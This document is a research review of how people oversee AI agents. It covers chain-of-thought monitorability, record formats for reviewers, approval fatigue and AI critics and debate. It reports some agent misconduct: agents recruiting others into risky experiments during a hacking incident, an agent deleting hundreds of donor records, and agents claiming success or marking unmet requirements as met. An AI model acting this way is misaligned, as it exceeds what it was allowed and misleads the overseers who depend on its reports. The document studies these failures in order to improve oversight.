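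These positions are compatible, because training that puts no pressure on the reasoning does little to teach a model either to disguise it or to make it a valid argument. Puduppully and colleagues' results support both positions. On the longest problems, a model trained without traces got 18 percent right, barely above the 15 percent it could have scored by always answering zero, while the model with ordinary traces got 58 percent. These were also the problems where the written steps were most necessary and most often invalid.

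Reasoning text can also be useful for monitoring without being accurate enough to explain the model's computation, as long as some sentences appear more often in bad runs than in good ones. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, and an incriminating passage appears in half of those runs and in one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. Finding such a passage raises the chance of misbehaviour from 0.1 to about 33 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation. Finding none only halves the chance, to 0.05 percent, so even a useful monitor cannot establish that a model is well behaved.

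Certifying that work is good is even harder, because an honest mistake may leave nothing suspicious in the transcript. The agent that deleted the charity's donors had no bad aim, so its reasoning could have been perfectly faithful and still contained only a sensible-sounding argument for matching by email address.

### What human readers have managed

The evidence that people can find bad intent in reasoning traces comes mainly from investigations. In August 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk published their reading of raw traces from a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary by Puduppully and colleagues, the three reported that agents coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one agent's trace included reasoning about whether to sacrifice its own success for the group.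 Recruiting another agent requires sending a message, an action that investigators can track. The thought of sacrifice may exist only in the text, so Kambhampati's objection applies more strongly to it.

An investigation of this kind shows what readers can find but not how much they miss. To measure that, experimenters need runs whose misbehaviour they already know about. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) provides such tests, but the readers are language models, so the scores do not apply to human reviewers.

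More direct tests of how people judge quality have had less encouraging results. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used models' analyses of possible security holes in code. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

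A jury of three language models did much worse, although it had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury agreed with them on only four. In one of the others, a model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but it is wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

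Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the model's reasoning in this task was connected to its answers. When they suppressed an internal signal linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. The link is only suggestive, but it illustrates their main point that evidence of faithful reasoning does not show that a reader can judge that reasoning.

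The experiments by Palod and by Fernandes also concern quality, but their results conflict on whether seeing a trace helps. Park and colleagues' study is the most useful here because they planted faults in reasoning and also counted false alarms, so we can apply Bayes' rule to their results. The calculation below uses their detection rates and assumes that 10 percent of the reasoning has the given fault.

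| Planted fault | Chance of the fault if the reader reports no error | Chance of the fault if the reader reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 7.4% | 21.8% |
| Invented detail | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| Contradiction | 3.9% | 33.1% |

These readers each judged a short piece of reasoning about an everyday moral situation, so the figures may overstate how well someone would do with a long technical log. Even with these short texts, when a reader found no error, the chance of a missing step fell only from 10 to 7.4 percent. Finding no error was better evidence against contradictions and invented details, which a reader can see in the text.

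## Choosing the format of the record

When an agent skips a step, the transcript contains nothing for a reviewer to notice, and tidying the text does not change that. A different format might help, such as one that lists what the task required next to what the agent did. Researchers have tested more than a dozen formats on people. Several made review faster or more pleasant, but few clearly helped people catch more flawed work.

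### A flowchart, a summary or a list of requirements

After watching users miss errors in the log of the browsing agent Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part, eight of them from the first study. The agent had already finished its work, and people had to say whether its answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The full log stayed available, and each display linked to screenshots with the relevant parts marked:

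- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, joined in the order in which they happened.
- The cited summary gave the answer with a short justification. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshot behind it.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made along the way. When the agent worked out the price of a museum membership, for example, it assumed that nobody would bring guests.

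| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but the test was weak. Each display had its own three questions, two of them with wrong answers, so one hard question could have produced much of the gap. Even with the same questions, the specification's 26-point lead over the flowchart would have a margin of error of about 28 points. People also went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the summary, so some of the specification's lead may come from that extra reading.

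People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative than the ranking. Most often they said that the process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the order of the steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. Others were reassured because there was evidence on the screen, although they had not opened all of it.

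The specification had the opposite weakness. Some people felt lost without the story of the run, and one said the context was "very torn apart". But they praised the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. One person ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays conveyed only confidence.

### The same log with requirements added

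In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising parts into one interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

The new interface showed the same log and screenshots, with requirements and assumptions underneath. Clicking a requirement scrolled the log to the relevant lines and highlighted them. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

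Accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary log and 77 percent with the new interface. The published percentages and averages are detailed enough to reconstruct the decisions behind those figures:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
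| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary log. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people using the ordinary log had rejected.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A manager could have used that doubt to decide which approvals needed a second look. With the new interface, people were just as sure when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. However, each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 decisions, and the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

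The gain in speed is also uncertain. People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the data are compatible with no difference. A real gain would be useful because reviewers could spend the time on another check. Several participants still found the amount of material overwhelming and the interface hard to learn.

### Check marks copied from the agent

The green check marks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the requirements by hand, following the agent's account of its own work, so the interface showed a green check mark next to any requirement the agent wrongly logged as met.

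The ordinary log contained the same false claims, but a reader had to find them in a long text written by the agent. A check mark makes the claim easy to see and looks like the result of an inspection. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted an answer because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, which is the same "reasonable process" argument applied to a longer list.

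Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that requirements wrongly marked as confirmed might have raised confidence. But they did not test a version without the marks, and the new interface also added highlights, links and a summary, any of which could have reassured people.

One remedy is to take each mark from a source that the agent does not control. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes software that examines the machine on which the agent worked, then gives each requirement a status. In one example, a user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two other automatic judges approved the run, but the software rejected it after checking the files stored on the device. This example compares software only with other software, so it doesn't show how people would respond to such marks. A wrong mark from an independent checker might reassure a reviewer even more than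 a wrong mark from the agent.

Check marks also don't show whether the work meets requirements that are not on the list. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants pointed out that they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Many people checked the parts that were easy to judge, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### Arguments for and against

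Another way to weaken a one-sided record is to show the case against it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims about the world were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Each participant judged 20, half of them true, and saw one of five things:

- the claim alone
- ten passages from Wikipedia
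- ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation
- ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, without a verdict
- the passages together with the verdict and explanation.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and the claims it got wrong, including for the groups that did not see its verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong |
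|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw both sides of the argument did much better than people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation when ChatGPT was wrong, but worse when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant, even though each group had only 16 people.

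These figures give almost the same sensitivity for the two formats. If agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, d′ is 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with both sides. The second argument made people less ready to agree with the model, but it did not make them better at telling when the model was right. (In Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments for and against also lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by less than the margin of error.)

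That trade is more worthwhile the more often the agent is wrong. The arguments lowered agreement with right verdicts by 14 points and with wrong ones by 21. If an agent gets a tenth of its work wrong, the arguments would help overall only if accepting flawed work did more than six times as much damage as rejecting sound work. That may well be true of a medical dose or a payment, but it is unlikely for a first draft.

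People who saw both arguments mostly chose the side that seemed stronger. This can fail because a model can make a strong case for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the false ranking, its opposing argument correctly put him fifth, and both sounded equally confident. In about a quarter of the comments explaining their decisions, people said that both sides had reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. A current model would probably argue both sides fluently, which would remove that clue.

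The passages did about as well as the two arguments on claims ChatGPT got wrong and somewhat better on claims it got right, with a d′ of 0.91. They are the closest thing in this experiment to an agent's raw evidence, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim to read, compared with 1.0 minute for the explanation. Adding the verdict and explanation to the passages saved no time. It may also have made people worse at catching ChatGPT's errors, since their accuracy was 43 percent instead of 54, though that difference could be due to chance.

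### Highlighted reasoning

Highlights add no text for the reader to get through. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. A reader could match the colours to see which part of the question each step relied on.

Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to maths and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of formats.

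| | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28% | 45% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The highlights made people about a quarter faster and much more likely to accept a wrong answer. If about half of the students saw each version, the 17-point rise in accepted errors has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on right answers is well within its margin of error. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14.

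Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still raise accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds as long as fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong. But even with only a tenth wrong, highlights would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

The colours probably misled people because a coloured number in the answer shows only that the number came from the question, not that the model used it correctly or used every fact it needed.

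### Steps that the reader can play through

A related group of researchers got the opposite result with a more elaborate display. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats: ordinary text, highlighted steps that appeared one at a time, lines of simple code with a panel of current values, or a graph in which arrows connected each number to the results it produced.

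| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Steps one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did better at both tasks with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, and the differences were statistically significant. None of the three was reliably faster than plain text, and accuracy did not differ reliably among them.

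The main limitation is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, better than any of the four groups. A format that merely made people more suspicious could therefore have looked like an improvement, and one correct solution per person is too few to measure false alarms. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because suspicion alone does not tell a reader where the fault is. (The paper also prints an identical test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is probably a copying error, but the separate comparisons between formats do not depend on it.)

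The high share of errors may also explain why colours helped here but did harm in the other experiment. Students will use colours to look for the next mistake if they have found one in almost every solution, but they may use colours as a reason to stop looking if they find half of the answers correct.

It is also unclear which feature helped. All three interactive formats put the problem and a summary of its key numbers next to the solution, while the ordinary version was a single text. Comparing each step with the original problem may have helped more than the buttons or the arrows. If so, applying this to agent records would only require keeping the user's request visible beside the work.

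### Six ways of laying out a solution

People often choose a format because it looks organised. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether such formats also help people check the reasoning. Fifty students each saw one problem in six layouts, some with a planted fault, and said which step, if any, was wrong. They also judged other problems for structure and trust, then chose the layout they found most helpful.

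| Layout | Noticed the planted fault | Picked the right step, of those who picked one | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
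| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A general template, then the solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

(The other five students saw no difference.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that the layouts people prefer are not the ones that best support checking. The layout with a plan followed by a solution fits that conclusion well. It got the most votes, but only 12 of 21 responses correctly identified the faulty step, compared with 21 of 22 for plain reasoning. The layout with a series of smaller questions fits less well, because it was nearly as popular as the plan layout and almost as good as plain reasoning for finding the faulty step.

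The paper also stresses that the preferred layouts produced more false alarms. But the difference was five mistakes versus two, which is too few to support a ranking.

The first column matters most to a reviewer who only has to accept or reject the work. It hardly varies between layouts, with people noticing between 92 and 96 percent of the planted faults in each. That is far better than reviewers usually do, and the set-up probably helped. People knew from the question that they should look for an error. They also saw the same problem six times, with the fault in only some versions, whereas an agent's reviewer has no correct version to compare with.

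People's preferences do not reliably show which format works best, but they are sometimes right. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants ranked the specification first on average, and Zhou's students rated the graph highest for finding errors. In both studies, the preferred format also had the best measured accuracy. Neither these studies nor Lim's justifies choosing a format by preference without measuring accuracy.

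### Finding the evidence in a long run

Most of these experiments used short texts. In a long run, a reviewer first has to find the few lines that matter. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs by web agents and marked every step that a reader would need in order to check the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three of them were marked. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

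Their system picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake, correct the location on the page and read off the right result. An ordinary link would often open the site's default page, and the user would have to rebuild the search. In a test with 14 people, the system reduced time and effort on the tasks that people completed correctly, but this does not show that it helps people catch more errors.

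Selecting evidence also creates a new way to miss a fault. The system found 86 percent of the pages the researchers had marked, so it missed about one in seven. The pages an agent relied on also may not include the page that would prove it wrong. The live page partly solves this problem because the user can search beyond what the agent looked at.

Two other displays help people navigate very long runs. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a research agent's run as a tree that includes the directions it put off or ruled out. This could expose choices that a final report leaves out. In one example, an agent working overnight adopts a scoring rule that throws away partly correct answers. Fourteen researchers rated the agent's decisions clearer and their workload lower with the tree than with a standard display, though these are only self-reports. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a more objective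 gain from a test in which eight people identified the files an agent had produced 74 seconds faster than with an existing tool. Looking up such facts is useful preparation for judging a run, but a reviewer who knows what an agent produced can still miss what is wrong with it.

### The formats compared

The table covers the formats for which there is a measure of how well people caught errors.

| Format and comparison | Catching flawed work | Confidence, trust and time | Strength of the test |
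|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart, cited summary or specification | 39%, 52% and 65% of wrong answers | Specification took about two minutes longer | Very weak: 12 people, different tasks for each format |
| Requirements and assumptions added to a log | No change, 13 of 24 wrong answers caught in both | More confidence in wrongly accepted answers; perhaps faster | Weak: 12 people, but balanced tasks |
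| Arguments for and against, compared with a one-sided explanation | Up from 35% to 56%, with more errors on right answers | People had to weigh two cases instead of taking a verdict | Moderate: 16 people per group, an old model |
| Source passages, compared with a one-sided explanation | 54% against 35% | More confidence; 2.5 minutes instead of 1.0 | Moderate: same experiment |
| Highlights on reasoning | Down from 72% to 55% | 15 seconds faster | Fairly good: 63 people, identical text |
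| Interactive steps, code or graph, compared with plain text | Faulty step found in 79 to 85% of cases, against 66% | Higher ratings; no reliable saving of time | Moderate: 125 people, but nine in ten solutions wrong |
| Six layouts of reasoning | 92 to 96% noticed in all of them | Plain steps got the highest reliance ratings | Weak: 50 people, few trials per layout |

No format in the table has both been strongly tested and clearly helped people decide whether to accept an agent's work. The best-supported result is a warning about highlights. The other evidence favours formats that lead the reader to something outside the agent's own account, as the source passages did and as the links to sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It gives little support to formats that retell the agent's steps more neatly.

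### Redesigning the charity's record

The record of the charity's donor list was clear, accurate and short, yet it hid the loss of 341 donors. A record of the same run could look like this:

| Part | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Request | Remove duplicate entries before we post the printed appeal. |
| Requirement: no donor appears twice | Partly checked. No email address appears twice. No check of names or postal addresses. |
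| Requirement: every donor is still on the list | Unknown. The script deleted 412 rows, and 341 of them had no email address. *Open the deleted rows.* |
| Requirement: every entry has a postal address | Not checked. |
| Assumption: rows with the same email address belong to the same donor | 342 rows in the original file have no email address. *Open these rows.* |
| Not found | An email address for 342 donors. |
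| Not done | Comparison with the charity's payment system. |
| Raw evidence | *Original file, new file, script, full log.* |

The second requirement makes the biggest difference. The agent never considered it, because its task was to remove entries. Someone at the charity would probably think of it if asked before the run what must still be true of the list afterwards. If the agent wrote the requirements after finishing, it would tend to list the ones it had met.

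Software fills in the status of each requirement by comparing the files. If it has no test for a requirement, the record shows "not checked" and the reviewer has to check it. If the statuses had come from the agent's final report instead, the same table could have shown green check marks beside "no duplicates" and "ready for the appeal". That version would probably be worse than the original log, because the reviewer would have even less reason to open the log.

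The list of assumptions needs the same care. An agent that has overlooked the blank email addresses cannot report that it assumed there were none. A count of the rows that do not fit the rule is useful here, and a script can produce it whenever an agent matches records by a column. Two of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants became suspicious when the list was short or empty, and they were right to be, since an empty list may only mean that nobody looked for assumptions.

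The links open the deleted rows first. The agent's evidence was the new file, where everything looks fine. In the deleted rows, the email column is almost entirely blank, and a staff member who knows the donors would recognise names that should have stayed. Anyone who wants the order of events can open the full log with one click. Putting the log behind a click is unlikely to do much harm, since Sun and colleagues found no clear difference in acceptance when readers had to open the reasoning themselves.

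This redesign benefits from hindsight. A designer who does not know where the next fault will be can still set requirements for each type of task. The reviewer should see what the agent deleted if the task deletes records, and where the agent did and did not look if the task collects them. The second rule might have helped Magentic-UI's users notice the missing tuna recipes.

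## Running the review and testing it with planted faults

A reviewer can read a good record from top to bottom and still follow the agent's story past the fault. Deciding what to look for beforehand makes the reviewer less dependent on what the agent chose to mention. Here is one order for a review, applied to the charity's donor list:

1. Write down the requirements before opening the record. Every donor must still be on the list, nobody may appear twice, and every entry needs a postal address.
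2. Check the result against evidence that the agent did not write. The payment system has 341 more donors than the new list.
3. Read the log for assumptions and gaps. The script keeps the first row for each email address, and nothing in the log tests what happens to rows without one.
4. Decide, and note the evidence for each requirement. If an important requirement has no evidence, hold the work back.

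The charity's reviewer would find the fault at step 2, before reading any of the agent's reasons. The evidence on this procedure covers its separate steps, not the whole sequence, and some of it is unfavourable.

### Committing to a view first

Writing down requirements is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three other forms on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the pictures it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Depending on the form, people chose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

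| Found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, though people did even better with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (the averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent). The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than the other two.

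Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort. That holds for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, but almost everyone failed that task when the AI was wrong. In spotting the right ingredient alone, people who enjoy mental effort gained 21 percentage points and the others gained 17.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, made all 400 of their participants answer before they saw an AI's advice. The questions included two difficult ones from the US law school admission test. One group then saw ordinary advice, and the others saw advice with an added safeguard. These are the results for cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

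| Safeguard | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify the advice | 71% | 44% |
| Highlights on words the AI was unsure of | 52% | 38% |
| An argument that left the answer unstated | 58% | 37% |

People without a safeguard accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even after committing to an answer first. Everyone committed first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted even more otherwise. Only 36 percent of first answers were right, and many people who took wrong advice had first answers that were also wrong.

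The plain reminder was the only safeguard that clearly made people more selective, but it did not do so in the experiment's other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to ignore a fixed warning once they have seen it often enough.

The least favourable result comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in four stages, from 90 percent to zero.

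Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last stage, people who had judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The first answers of people who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, but they abandoned some of the right ones when the AI disagreed. They also became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse. Only six of the 48 people mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

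Another trial also found no clear difference. In it, 70 US doctors worked through written cases and averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the doctors gave theirs first (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines*).

These results may differ because people had different ways to check their answers when they disagreed with the AI. Someone who had noticed bread on a plate could look again and see it. The doctors could replay the recording, but they had already heard it, and they had only their verdict of "normal" to set against a supposedly excellent machine. A reviewer who has only a verdict has little to support it when an AI disagrees.

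A written requirement is more useful because the reviewer can test it. To check that "every donor must still be on the list", the reviewer counts the donors, and the count does not depend on who seems more confident. Writing requirements also helps with the hardest part of the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which was thinking of the right thing to test. But none of these experiments asked people to write requirements, so the evidence for this is indirect. A poor list can also leave faults unchecked. If the charity's reviewer writes only "no duplicates", they will check the same thing the agent did.

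### Outside evidence, then the log

The evidence for step 2 is stronger. Links to sources made people more selective in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and people who read source passages caught more of ChatGPT's errors than people who read its explanation.

A trial that Bihorac describes shows what this check can catch. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and an AI to consult. For half the doctors, three of the AI's suggestions contained planted errors. In one case, the patient's drooping eyelids and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the nerves fail to signal properly to the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of the muscles. A doctor who looked for that test in the case file would not have found it. Doctors with access to the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9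 percent for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers.

A reviewer can check an agent's report the same way, by asking for the original source for everything it cites. If the report mentions a test, the reviewer opens the test's output. If no independent source exists, the reviewer can create a small one, for example by running the script on a list of two donors without email addresses.

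Checking work against outside evidence takes time, and the evidence may contain the same error as the work. If the charity's payment system had also merged donors who lacked an email address, the two totals might have matched.

There are two reasons to check the result before reading the log. Nobody can be reassured by a log they have not read yet, and a mismatch such as 341 missing donors tells the reviewer what to look for in it. The reviewer can then start from each requirement and search for the line that would show the agent met it, instead of reading from the top. Useful places to look include:

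- filters, matching rules and default values, which decide what the agent leaves out
- searches that stopped after one page or one source
- errors after which the agent changed its method
- claims in the final report for which the log has no tool result.

This is the least proven step. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to an agent's log, people accepted as many wrong answers as before. But those requirements came from the agent's account of its own work, and the reviewers had not written any themselves. The reviewer can read the agent's reasoning last. It may reveal a doubt worth checking, but it is also the most likely place to find a persuasive argument for a bad choice.

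Feeling confident is a poor substitute for evidence when making the decision. On the law school questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they judged it correctly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. The charity's reviewer might answer that every donor has an email address, which is false but easy to check.

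### Repeated requests for approval

Few people could follow four steps fifty times a day. Yet many coding agents ask for permission before each command, and each request is a small review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they do push back on larger, less frequent decisions. But they may reject many plans because they want something else, not because they have found a fault.

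To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the commands past auto mode, a program that checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. The published totals give the full breakdown:

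| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89 percent of the commands. Of the 116 it allowed, testers caught six, or about 5 percent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. A person who approves every step would therefore have added very little to the automatic check in this experiment.

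Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

The experiment supports a change that Anthropic was making to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. The announcement also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

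The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This also makes the reviewer's job easier, since a mistake in a copy of the donor list matters much less than one in the original. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

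Mitchell and colleagues conclude more broadly from research on automation that "oversight degrades the overseer". Long sessions tire reviewers, and people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. Quick approvals from tired reviewers also make worse feedback for training agents.

The paper recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before reviewing all of its changes together. It also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. These are sensible precautions, but this is a position paper that did not test them on people who review agents. Some of its evidence on fatigue comes from developers describing their own experience.

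### Help from another AI

A second AI can look for faults without getting tired, but its help may make the human reviewer more inclined to agree with an AI without making them better at finding faults.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether an AI could help people answer the 122 questions it was least sure about. On their own, people answered 28.4 percent correctly. When they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they answered 38.3 percent correctly, slightly more than the AI's 37.7 percent.

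About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, although these were little more than a third of the total. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as overreliance. It is a sign that the help did little to expose errors, but people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the figures don't show that it misled them overall. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have used the suggestions differently.

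In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones and sent people those it had low confidence in. This helped on some factual and reading questions but not on three sets of questions about detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote questions about the advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI that writes a reviewer's checklist could leave out the most important question in the same way, which is a good reason for the reviewer to write the requirements first.

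The form of the help matters too. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI assistant for people who check facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

AI critics can point out specific faults. In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had planted. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs. Having an AI point out faults for a reviewer to check is better than asking it whether the work is acceptable, because the reviewer can test a claim such as "this line ignores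 refunds".

Debate gives the reviewer two opposing critics. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about stories they could not read. Judges were right 84 percent of the time when two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and 74 percent when a single person argued for one answer, which might be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that people judged disputed factual claims up to 10 percent more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from one AI.

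These results are more encouraging than those for ChatGPT's arguments for and against, which made people warier but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. One likely reason is that the debaters in the story experiments could answer each other and quote the text, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. To review an agent's work in the same way, two critics would have to cite lines of the log or rows of the finished file, with links that the reviewer can open. Both sides in the story experiments also had access to all the relevant facts, whereas a debate about the donor list will not reveal the blank email addresses if neither critic thinks of them.

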